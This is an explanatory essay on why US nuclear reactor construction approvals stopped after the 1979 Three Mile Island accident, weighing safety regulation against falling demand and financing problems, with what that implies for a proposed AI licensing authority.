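# The post-1979 halt in US nuclear reactor licensing and what it implies for a single AI licensing authority

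## How was a US reactor approved, and what happened at Three Mile Island?

Building or running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires the federal government's permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a body of five commissioners with a large technical staff, has been responsible for granting it since 1975. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and for decades afterwards the NRC approved no construction of a new power reactor. Writers on technology policy cite the episode when they ask whether one regulator can halt a technology.

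There are two competing explanations for the halt. The regulation explanation is that safety rules were the main cause, because they made reactors more expensive and their final cost hard to predict. The cost-and-demand explanation is that slower growth in electricity use, expensive financing, poor management and competing power sources would have ended reactor orders whatever the NRC did.

The dispute bears on proposals for an AI licensing authority, a single public body whose approval a developer would need before deploying an advanced AI system. If the NRC's rules stopped reactors, such an authority could plausibly stop AI too, perhaps without formally refusing an application. The reactor record is much weaker evidence about what licensing does to a technology that customers want and investors are eager to fund if the market was what stopped reactors. Judging between the two explanations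 requires knowing what the NRC decided, what it left to others, and who paid for the plants.

### The two approvals

A new reactor began with a reactor order, a private contract in which a utility bought the reactor's steam supply system from a manufacturer. This was the first step that committed substantial money. Early buyers ran little risk. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, reports that in 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility the complete 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant for a fixed $66 million. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to start a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such "turnkey" contracts before they stopped offering them. After that, utilities bore most of the risk of cost overruns.

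The utility then needed a construction permit, the federal approval to start building. Congress had set out the procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which first opened nuclear power to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how it worked. The utility submitted a safety analysis, and the agency's staff examined the proposed site, construction specifications, plan of operation and safety features. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, carried out a separate review. At first the staff and the committee both advised the commissioners directly. Later, a panel from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board considered their advice and ruled on the application, but the commissioners could take up any case and make the final decision. Opponents of a plant could contest it at a hearing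 as "intervenors".

The advisory committee could not veto anything. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie. The committee had reservations, but the commissioners granted the permit anyway, which started a bitter quarrel with Congress.

A utility could get a construction permit before the design was finished if it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Once the plant was complete, the utility needed an operating licence to load fuel and run it. Before granting it, the agency checked that the plant fully met its safety requirements.

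Regulators split the decision in two because, as they openly admitted, they knew too little to make it all at once. In the 1950s no reactor type had proved itself the best and nobody could write universal standards, so regulators judged each plant individually. The two steps let construction begin while they investigated unsettled safety questions and prescribed changes to the initial plans. Walker and Wellock report that officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no alternative if reactors were to be built quickly.

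The drawback for the utility was that it could spend most of a plant's cost before learning whether it would be allowed to run the plant. In the late 1980s, utility executives complained to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the second step let the NRC and intervenors back into the process after construction, when changes cost the most. Since 1989, the NRC has offered a combined licence, which covers building and operating in one decision. The older procedure also left plants exposed to backfits, which are new safety requirements that the regulator applies to plants it has already approved, whether they are under construction or running.

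### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the NRC

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed US reactors. It also made the country's nuclear weapons and had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, which influenced how it viewed safety rules. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, warned in 1955 that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The conflict became public over emergency cooling. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor core after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core or it will melt. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break that had drained the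 vessel. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and the AEC's staff did not think existing designs were fundamentally flawed. But the commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from its overseers in Congress, partly because it feared slowing reactor sales.

In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission hurriedly published interim rules that in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities faced having to run their plants at lower power. For plants already approved, this was a backfit. The hearings that followed took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the final rule made only small but important changes to the interim one. The episode is mixed evidence for the regulation explanation. It is an early case of rules tightening on plants that utilities had already designed, eight years before Three Mile Island.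 But the regulator that tightened them was an eager promoter of the industry, and it was responding to an experiment with an alarming result.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman that year, told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles and would act as a "referee serving the public interest". Critics wanted a clearer separation between regulating the industry and promoting it. Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave the agency's research and development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and civilian regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

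The NRC, in a timeline of its first fifty years, explains the split by the AEC's conflict of interest. That is true, but Walker and Wellock add a motive that sits oddly with the agency's later reputation. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, speed it up. So the NRC owed its existence partly to people who wanted stricter oversight and partly to people who wanted more reactors sooner. What changed in law was that safety judgements no longer had to compete with a duty to develop the technology. (The NRC's 2025 mission statement brings some of the old language back, with its reference to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.)

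### How a utility recovered the cost

Neither the AEC nor the NRC decided whether a plant would make money. For most private utilities that power lay with state commissions, which set the price of electricity. A utility typically held a local monopoly, and in exchange the state allowed it to collect a fixed revenue, roughly:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

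The rate base is the value of the plant and equipment on which the utility may earn a return. A power station could normally enter it only if the utility had spent the money prudently and the station was "used and useful", meaning it was serving customers. In *Public Risk Private Profit*, a critique of more recent nuclear projects, Cooper counts this rule among the fundamentals of consumer protection and objects to state laws that let utilities charge customers in advance.

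Under the ordinary rule, a utility therefore had to finance a reactor for years before it earned anything from it, so the total cost depended on both overnight cost and lead time. Overnight cost is what the plant would cost if the builder could finish it instantly, with no interest during construction. Lead time is the number of years from the start of site work to commercial operation. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* separates overnight cost from the costs that come with time. In a made-up example, a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, spending is spread evenly over construction, and interest compounds at 10 per cent a year. With a lead time of six years, the utility has about $1.37 billion tied up when the plant opens. With a lead time of twelve years, it has about $1.93 billion tied up in the same plant.

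How much a plant raises electricity prices depends on demand. If the state allows a 10 per cent return on that $1.93 billion, customers owe $193 million a year for it, before depreciation or fuel. A utility selling 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year must add 1.9 cents to the price of each. If its sales double, the addition falls to about 1 cent. During the 1960s American electricity use was doubling roughly every ten years, so a utility could expect to spread the cost of an expensive plant over growing sales. Without growth, the same plant raises bills steeply, and the state commission may doubt whether anyone needs it.

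A cancelled plant fared worst under the "used and useful" test because it served nobody. *Letter from the Editor*, on the pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights, says that some state regulators refused to let cancelled projects into the rate base as building costs rose and the expected demand failed to appear. Such refusals seem to have been the less common outcome. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, an article in the journal *Energy*, reports that the great majority of cancellation costs fell on ratepayers and taxpayers, who had little or no say in planning the plants. Still, a utility deciding whether to keep building could not be sure how its own state would rule. The executives who spoke to GAO listed the two-step licence and the risk that state agencies would disallow construction costs as separate risks.

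A federal agency decided whether a reactor was safe enough to run, and a separate state body decided whether its owner would get the money back, so no single regulator had full control over a project. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, the Energy Information Administration's 1983 survey of abandoned projects, cited demand, finance and regulatory problems among the causes.

### The accident

By early 1979 the NRC was already retreating from its more confident statements about risk. In 1975 a large study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had concluded that reactors were far less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics objected that the data did not support the comparisons in the study's summary, and in January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary.

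The accident happened ten weeks later, in the second of Three Mile Island's two reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* traces it to a fault outside the nuclear part of the plant. At about four in the morning, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, but an instrument in the control room indicated that it had closed.

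Cooling water now poured out as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which looked high enough. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators feared it would overfill the pressurizer and cut its flow to a trickle. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

The AEC's long hearings had dealt with emergency cooling after a break in a large pipe, which regulators and industry considered the most likely cause of an accident requiring such cooling. At Three Mile Island, no large pipe broke, and the emergency cooling system worked until operators turned it down. Walker and Wellock note that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but that nobody had collected the reports or passed them on.

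Very little radiation escaped, because the containment building around the reactor held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 got out. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received on average about 1 millirem above normal. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural background radiation there gives 100 to 125 a year. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

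People living nearby could not know this at the time. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave, and the NRC's chairman worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. The NRC later found that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left over five days. In one survey afterwards, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, though polls also indicated that the public did not want existing plants to close.

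President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report strongly criticised the plant's owner and the NRC. The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It thought the agency was too focused on licensing new plants and not attentive enough to the safety of those already running, and found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split. It proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president, but this did not happen.

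The official criticism in 1979 was that the NRC had been too lax. Even so, the Kemeny commission did not call for a moratorium on building or operating reactors. The NRC responded with new requirements for equipment, control rooms, operator training and emergency planning, and it applied many of them to half-built plants.

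## Which approvals stopped after 1979, and who stopped them?

New construction permits stopped after the 1979 accident, but more than half of the reactors that already held one later received operating licences. People often say "approved" or "licensed" for both decisions, so it helps to count them separately, as the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* does.

| Period | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences | Operable reactors at end of period |
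|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 9 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 2 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 19 | 87 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 28 | 111 |
| 1990–96 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| 1997–2011 | 0 | 0 | 104 |

The NRC issued 48 construction permits in its first five years. The last two date from 1979, but the NRC gives only the year, so it is unclear whether they came before or after the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March. It approved no further construction until it granted four combined licences in 2012.

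The NRC issued no full-power operating licences in 1979, but it issued 51 between 1980 and 1996, all to plants with older permits, and one more in 2015. Those 52 are among the 132 full-power licences ever issued under the two-step procedure. The number of operable reactors peaked at 112 in 1990.

### The pause in operating licences

The Energy Information Administration reports that the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months after the accident. The NRC also made new licences conditional on approved state and local evacuation plans, which later gave local governments leverage over nearby plants.

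Licensing resumed slowly. In April 1980 the NRC (1980) reported that it had issued no operating licence in March and expected to issue three in the fiscal year ending that September. It granted 13 full-power licences from 1980 to 1983, a fairly modest slowdown from the 17 granted from 1975 to 1978.

These counts don't include the cost of delay. At the 10 per cent rate in the earlier made-up example, ten idle months add about 8 per cent to the money tied up in a finished plant. The pause ended no project by itself, but it hurt the utilities whose plants it delayed.

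### The applications that never got an answer

Utilities still waiting for a construction permit fared much worse. The NRC had 34 units under permit review at the end of November 1978 (NRC 1978) and 25 at the end of August 1979 (NRC 1979). The number on the day of the accident was probably between those two.

The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists 28 units that were still awaiting a permit when their owners cancelled them in 1979 or later. (This count excludes Tyrone 1 and Perry 2, which the NRC also puts in that group, apparently by mistake, since both already had permits.) Twenty-seven were ordinary utility projects, and the other was Clinch River, a government-backed breeder reactor in Tennessee.

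The NRC took almost three years to decide what it would require of these applicants. In April 1980 it reported that it did not expect to complete any permit reviews before the end of September 1981. In October 1980 it asked for comments on three options. It could resume licensing under the old rules, with the changes it had already ordered for plants seeking operating licences. It could wait until it had finished all the new rules it was planning, on matters such as siting and severe core damage. Or it could resume licensing but require extra commitments from these applicants in the areas where new rules were coming.

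Most commenters wanted the old rules with the limited changes. Bechtel, a large engineering firm, and Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility with two units awaiting permits, warned that the extra commitments could delay permits significantly. The Department of the Interior wanted the NRC to issue no permits until it had rewritten its siting rules. The NRC rejected both positions and chose to resume issuing permits with the extra commitments. It published the final rule in the Federal Register (1982) on 15 January, and it took effect on 16 February, nearly 35 months after the accident.

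The rule required each applicant to study the risks of its plant and site, to leave openings in the containment building in case the NRC later required a vent, and to install equipment to control hydrogen. The containment also had to withstand an internal pressure of at least 45 pounds per square inch if all the metal cladding around the fuel reacted with water and gave off hydrogen. The NRC reasoned that a utility could fairly easily leave room for later changes in a plant it had not started building. But the agency acknowledged that preparing for every possible future rule could force major redesigns and delay construction unnecessarily.

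In practice the freeze ended somewhat before the final rule was issued. On 14 July 1981 the NRC's director of licensing told applicants that the commissioners had authorised the staff to review their applications against a draft of the rule (Eisenhut, 1981, *Licensing Requirements for Pending Construction Permit and Manufacturing License Applications*). An applicant willing to accept the draft could therefore move forward after about 27 months.

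None of the 28 units got a permit, but the NRC's list shows no refusals among them. Their owners cancelled four in 1979, ten in 1980, three in 1981, eight in 1982 and three in 1983.

Regulation plausibly explains the loss of many of the 17 units that dropped out before 1982. For most of that time, their owners could not have started building even if they had wanted to, and nobody could tell them when they could. But the freeze does not explain all 17, because New York State blocked two of them, the New Haven units, on its own authority.

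The other 11 units were still in the queue when the NRC published its rule, and their owners cancelled them anyway. They included Black Fox 1 and 2 in Oklahoma and Allens Creek 1 in Texas. The Energy Information Administration cites both projects as documented cases where the utility or its state commission concluded that a nuclear plant was no longer the cheapest choice. Including accumulated interest, the owners lost $390 million on Black Fox and $362 million on Allens Creek. Boston Edison and its partners lost $394 million on Pilgrim 2, which they cancelled in September 1981, two months after Eisenhut's letter. It is hard to say how much of that money was spent on waiting, but utilities that had already spent so much would presumably have collected a permit if they had still wanted the plant.

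The best evidence on this point comes from Duke Power, which planned three reactors at Perkins in North Carolina and three at Cherokee in South Carolina. Duke told the NRC that the two sets were meant to be identical and asked it to exempt Perkins from the new rule, because Cherokee already had its permits. Duke cancelled all three Perkins units and two of the Cherokee units in 1982, and the last Cherokee unit, about 18 per cent complete, in 1983. Having permits made almost no difference to how long the project lasted, which suggests that the lack of them was not what stopped Perkins. This is only one company, however, and Cherokee too would have had to meet new safety requirements before it could run.

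Like Duke, other utilities gave up units they had permission to build. According to the Energy Information Administration, utilities cancelled 40 units from 1980 to 1982, and 23 of them already had a construction permit or an authorisation for limited work on the site.

No one filed new permit applications as the backlog shrank. GAO's *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989) reports that no utility had ordered a reactor since 1978. Once the owners of Clinch River and of the two Skagit/Hanford units in Washington State gave up in 1983, the NRC had no permit applications left to decide.

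### When the regulator did say no

The best-documented refusal came at the second step, in January 1984, when a licensing board, one of the panels that heard cases for the NRC, denied Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for Byron, a two-reactor plant in northern Illinois. The refusal lasted nine months. The later appeal ruling, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, sets out the history.

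The trouble began in early 1982, when an NRC team visiting the site found that contractors had been careless in testing and certifying the people who inspected their work. The team found no serious construction defects, but poorly qualified inspectors might have missed some, and the NRC could not recheck the whole plant itself.

Commonwealth Edison therefore tested the inspectors by repeating a sample of their inspections. Properly certified staff reinspected all the work they could still reach from each sampled inspector's first 90 days. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95 per cent of his decisions on things like dimensions and at least 90 per cent of his judgements on welds. If he failed, the company rechecked his work from the next 90 days. If he failed again, it rechecked all his remaining work of that type.

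The board ruled in January without waiting for the final results, which arrived in February. It had doubts about two contractors, one for electrical work and one for piping, whose work had not been completely rechecked. It stressed that it did not think the company was unable or unwilling to run a reliable inspection programme.

Commonwealth Edison appealed, and the appeal board issued its first decision on 7 May (NRC, 1984). The judges agreed that the licensing board had been right to withhold a licence while the doubts remained, but thought it should have waited for the results, and sent the case back. In August, the NRC's secretary told the parties that the commissioners had voted 5–0 not to review that decision (Chilk, 1984, *ALAB-770*).

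At the new hearing the company showed that all the sampled inspectors had met the 95 per cent standard, although five had at first fallen short on welds. The plant's engineers examined the discrepancies and judged that none affected safety. After seeing this new evidence, the licensing board reversed its own decision and authorised Byron's licences on 16 October. The appeal board upheld the authorisation on 20 December.

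Byron partly supports both explanations. The board withheld permission from a plant that was already largely built in 1982, although nobody had found a serious defect in it. A banker considering a loan for another reactor would have noticed the refusal. But the board objected to how the owner had supervised its contractors, which is closer to bad management than to a tightening safety standard. The owner also got its licence within a year by producing the evidence.

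Regulators had also objected to proposed plants before the accident. The Energy Information Administration reports that the AEC revoked a permit for a plant at Malibu, California, because the owner had not shown that the ground was geologically sound. Federal regulators found the site at Perryman, Maryland, unsuitable because too many people and some hazardous materials were nearby. The owners cancelled both projects in 1972.

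A permit could also expire because of delays, without being refused. At Bailly in Indiana, the owner's construction permit expired during a long stoppage that began with an examination of the plant's design and continued because consumer groups intervened. The owner cancelled the plant in 1981, when it was less than 1 per cent built. The Energy Information Administration found that nuclear power had lost its cost advantage here too, so the expired permit was probably not the only reason for the cancellation.

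### The states had a veto of their own

A state could refuse a plant even if it had a federal permit. Many states required a certificate stating that the public needed the plant, and without one a utility could not count on recovering its costs. The Energy Information Administration found six units whose owners cancelled them after a state refused this certificate: Tyrone 1 in Wisconsin, and Jamesport 1 and 2, New Haven 1 and 2 and Sterling in New York. All but the New Haven units already had construction permits from the NRC.

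The states gave different reasons. New York's siting board thought a coal plant would give the Jamesport utility a better mix of fuels. It rejected New Haven because one of the two owners had not firmly committed to the project, and it withdrew Sterling's certificate after new forecasts cast doubt on the need for the plant. Wisconsin's commission was not convinced that the state's own residents needed Tyrone's power. Critics suspected an anti-nuclear bias because the commissioners who cited weak demand also ordered a study of a coal plant on the same site. The proposed coal plant was about as large as the main owner's share of the reactor, which suggests that demand was not their only concern.

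California stopped certifying new nuclear sites under a state law passed in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island and independently of the NRC. The law exempted plants already under construction at the start of 1977 and barred all others until there was a solution for reprocessing fuel and disposing of nuclear waste and the state had studied building reactors underground. Utilities blamed the law for the loss of two planned units at Stanislaus and partly for the loss of two more at Sundesert. They sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. A federal appeals court sided with the state in 1981 because the law dealt with economics and planning, which states control, and not with radiation hazards, which federal law leaves to the NRC. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983.

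State commissions could also prevent a utility from recovering all the money it had already spent on a plant. The Energy Information Administration reviewed commission rulings on 21 cancelled projects. For 16 of them, at least one commission allowed partial recovery, which usually meant that customers repaid the investment over about ten years but paid no return on the balance. On those terms, shareholders bore roughly a third of the loss. For five projects, at least one commission refused any recovery. In Oregon, voters had passed a measure that barred utilities from charging for property that did not serve customers, and the state's commissioner made two companies write off their investment in Pebble Springs against shareholders' equity. New York, by contrast, let utilities recover the full cost of five units it had refused to certify.

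Finished plants faced the same risk. The utility executives who had complained to GAO about it also wanted Congress to define more clearly what state agencies and public interest groups could do in licensing.

At Shoreham, on Long Island, state and local governments stopped a plant that was ready to run. Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part in emergency planning because they believed people could not leave the area safely in time. Their refusal gave them control over whether the plant could meet the NRC's evacuation rule. The NRC was already issuing orders on a low-power licence for Shoreham in May 1984. Almost five years later, GAO reported that state and local bodies had delayed the start-up of completed plants at Shoreham and at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to hand the plant to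 the state for closure, and it never entered commercial service. Seabrook received its licence the next year and went into operation.

### Is it true that the NRC approved no reactor for decades?

The claim is true if "approved" refers to construction. The NRC issued construction permits in 1979 and did not authorise construction of another new power reactor until 2012, so 32 full calendar years passed without an approval.

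Between 1980 and 1996, 51 US reactors received full-power licences, so it is wrong to say that operating licences stopped after 1979 or that no new reactors opened after Three Mile Island.

The NRC issued 48 permits from 1975 to 1979, which rules out the stronger claim that it approved nothing between its creation in 1975 and 2012. A narrower claim is that no utility that first applied to the NRC, rather than to its predecessor, the AEC, got a reactor running until recently. The NRC's yearly table isn't enough to check this because it shows when permits were issued, but not when utilities applied for them.

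The NRC delayed new reactors from March 1979 until at least July 1981, when no utility could get a construction permit, whatever the merits of its plant. After 1983 it had no applications to refuse, and none arrived until companies began applying for combined licences in 2007. Because nobody was seeking approval for 23 of the 32 years without one, "the NRC refused to approve new reactors" is the least accurate way to describe the halt.

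Regulation could still have stopped reactors without a single refusal if utilities chose not to apply because they expected the NRC's rules to make any new plant too expensive. If regulation caused the halt, it must have done so mainly by deterring utilities in this way, so it matters when they stopped ordering reactors and what had changed by then.

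## Were reactor orders collapsing before the accident?

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. American utilities ordered 107 reactors from 1972 to 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none from 1979 to 1982. The Energy Information Administration published the yearly figures in its 1983 survey of abandoned projects.

| Year | Reactor orders | Cancellations | Cancelled after construction began | Orders still standing at year's end |
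|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | 0 | 131 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 0 | 162 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 203 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 0 | 224 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 215 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 217 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 211 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 199 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 191 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 175 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 169 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 151 |

A unit counts as cancelled here only if the utility had ordered its steam supply system and later gave it up. An announced plan doesn't count. Neither does a permit application alone, because applying cost only $125,000 and didn't commit the utility to build.

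Before the accident, orders had fallen from about 36 a year to about three. Unless orders would otherwise have recovered, the accident can explain only the loss of those last three a year. Even that loss mattered little, because utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978, as Gielecki and Hewlett note in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994). Of the 100 cancellations in the table, 52 came before 1979, and in half of those the owner had not yet applied for a construction permit.

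The downturn in reactor orders began in the second half of 1974. By the end of September, utilities had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered and cancelled nine, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's last annual report on the industry, quoted in Davis (2019), *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Energy Information Administration counts seven cancellations for the whole year. The AEC blamed an unexpected drop in electricity demand, and inflation that made it hard for utilities to raise capital. In the same report, it claimed to have cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months.

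The AEC was about to be abolished and had reason to flatter its own record. But Ehrlich (1979) provides independent evidence in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The average waits he reports are longer than the AEC's figure, but they also fell, from 35 months for permits issued in 1972 to 31 in 1974 and 25 in 1976. Permits were therefore arriving faster when utilities stopped ordering reactors. Davis concludes that the events of 1974, rather than the accident, ended the American nuclear build, whereas Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the accident halted the fleet's growth.

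### What reasons did utilities give?

The Energy Information Administration hired a contractor to find out why utilities had canceled the 100 units. If a project had cost more than $50 million and a regulatory commission had already ruled on it, the contractor took the reasons from the commission's written decision. For all other projects, the contractor asked the utility.

Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in about half the cancellations, and for 17 units they gave no other reason. Difficulty raising money contributed to 44 cancellations and was the only reason for five. Utilities cited regulation (changing rules, licensing delays and doubt about future standards) for 37 units, or 38 in the survey's detailed table, but never as the only reason. Nuclear power's lost cost advantage over the alternatives was a reason for 18 units and the only reason for five. The last reason, refusal of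 a state certificate, applied to six units.

The Energy Information Administration warned against reading these counts as a ranking, with demand first and regulation a distant third. The five categories add up to more than 150 citations for 100 units, so some units had more than one cited reason. Only a detailed study of each decision could show which reason mattered most.

The fact that regulation is never the only reason cited is especially weak evidence against the regulation explanation. Safety rules usually stop a reactor by delaying it and raising its cost until the utility can't finance it or finds that coal is cheaper. The utility could then truthfully cite finance or lost cost advantage and never mention regulation. The survey similarly treats regulation as insufficient by itself to justify a cancellation, but able to create conditions that are sufficient. The counts could also overstate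 regulation's role, because a utility that no longer needed a plant soon could let construction slow and then blame the new rules that arrived in the meantime.

Utilities also had a motive to blame outside events instead of their own decisions, because commissions were deciding who would pay for abandoned plants. Poor management is not among the five main reasons given for the 100 failed projects, which suggests that some utilities were not candid.

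Other surveys produced similar lists. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covers plants of every kind, lists slower demand growth first, difficulty financing construction second, and a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system third, followed by doubts about the future of nuclear power and construction problems such as low productivity. The S.M. Stoller Corporation's *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions* drew on senior managers at utilities with about two-thirds of the country's nuclear commitments. Finance, slower demand growth, delay or unpredictability in licensing and construction, and hostile state policy had triggered most of those utilities' recent decisions to cancel or postpone reactors. The agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it appears, because both Stoller and the Energy Information Administration relied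 heavily on what utilities told them.

Ehrlich instead measured lost time. His study is dated February 1979, so the accident could not have influenced it. He assigned a cause to each postponement at 84 reactors that were under construction in August 1977. On average, the reactors were 26 months behind the dates their owners had set when they received their construction permits. Revised demand forecasts accounted for 27 per cent of the delay, finance for 19 per cent and problems in managing the projects for 18 per cent. All government action, including court rulings and state referendums, accounted for 19 per cent. The NRC's share was no more than about two months per reactor. By contrast, lower demand forecasts delayed the four reactors of the Harris project in North Carolina by an average of 54 months.

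These figures probably understate the effect of regulation. Ehrlich measured delay against the owners' targets, so he missed any time they had already allowed for existing rules. He also acknowledged that uncertainty about regulation might have contributed to some financial delays, although he thought the utilities' general money troubles were a bigger factor. Regulation also mattered more before construction began. In a separate sample of 24 projects, permits arrived ten months late on average, mostly because of unsettled safety and environmental questions.

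### Why did slower demand hit reactor orders so hard?

Electricity demand grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had made fuel and electricity more expensive and slowed the economy. Most utilities were unprepared because they had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without allowing for prices or economic growth.

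A modest change in demand growth greatly changes how many plants a utility needs. A hypothetical utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts would need about 9,700 megawatts more after ten years if demand grew by 7 per cent a year, or roughly nine large reactors. At 3 per cent, it would need about 3,400 megawatts more, or three reactors. By the late 1970s, planning, licensing and building a reactor took ten years or more, so a utility had to commit long before it knew which forecast was right.

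Until 1972, the regional councils that coordinate the electricity grid forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7 per cent a year or more. For 1982 to 1991, their forecasts ranged from 1.8 per cent in the Northeast to 4.2 per cent in Texas. The forecasts fell too gradually to explain the collapse in reactor orders on their own. In 1975, when orders fell to four, seven of the nine councils still expected growth of more than 6 per cent a year.

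The backlog of earlier orders helps explain why ordering stopped so suddenly. At the end of 1975, 215 orders were still standing but only 57 reactors were operable, so utilities were expecting nearly three more reactors for each one they could run. They could respond to even a small cut in forecast electricity demand by ordering nothing new for several years. If demand growth stayed low, they could then postpone existing orders and eventually cancel them.

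Meanwhile, plants begun during the boom kept opening. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires. Koomey and Hultman (2011) calculate in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that this reserve margin jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. In 1980 GAO expected the country's generating capacity to be generally adequate until at least 1988.

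The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, is a useful test of how much demand mattered. According to the Energy Information Administration, it could raise all the capital it needed, unlike private utilities. GAO reports that a lower demand forecast led TVA to delay four reactors again in May 1980, moving the end of its building programme from 1990 to 1996. Its next forecast was lower still. In 1982 TVA cancelled four reactors that already had construction permits, after spending about $1.9 billion on them. Neither a shortage of capital nor the lack of a permit can explain that decision. Rising construction costs may still have contributed, since they make a plant harder to justify at any level of demand.

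### Why couldn't private utilities raise the money?

Private utilities, which supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity, had ordered 88 of the 100 cancelled reactors. Their finances got much worse during the 1970s. They raised about 30 per cent of their capital from outside investors in 1965, but needed to raise 53 per cent that way by 1980. By then investors had become wary of them, and the share of companies whose bonds had a solid investment rating (above Baa on Moody's scale) had fallen from 89 to 37 per cent.

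Selling shares was no better. In 1980 the average utility's shares sold for about 70 per cent of their book value (the net value of the assets behind them), down from 230 per cent in 1965. Suppose each existing share has $100 of assets behind it and earns 11.5 per cent, the industry's average return in 1980. To raise $100 for a new plant, the utility must sell about 1.43 shares at $70 each. If the plant also earns 11.5 per cent, it brings in only about $8 for each new share, compared with $11.50 for each old one, so average earnings per share fall. This gave managers a strong reason to build only what they needed to maintain service.

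High interest rates raised the cost of reactors most because they took so long to build. The average yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 per cent in 1965 to 13.4 per cent in 1980. If we again assume even spending and continuously compounding interest, the earlier hypothetical plant, with an overnight cost of $1 billion and a lead time of twelve years, would have tied up about $1.34 billion by the time it opened at the 1965 rate and about $2.48 billion at the 1980 rate. The real increase was smaller because of inflation, but the utility still had to raise the cash.

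The first crisis came in 1974, when Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, failed to pay a quarterly dividend, shaking investors' confidence. Ehrlich found that financial problems delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites between September and November of that year. The collapse in orders coincided much more closely with this crisis than with the later peak in interest rates.

### Was the accident the main cause?

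Koomey and Hultman argue that it was not. They accept that the accident led to rules that raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, but they doubt that utilities would have ordered many more reactors without it. They point to five other causes:

- slower growth in demand and the resulting excess of power plants
- high interest rates, which peaked at around 20 per cent in 1980 and 1981
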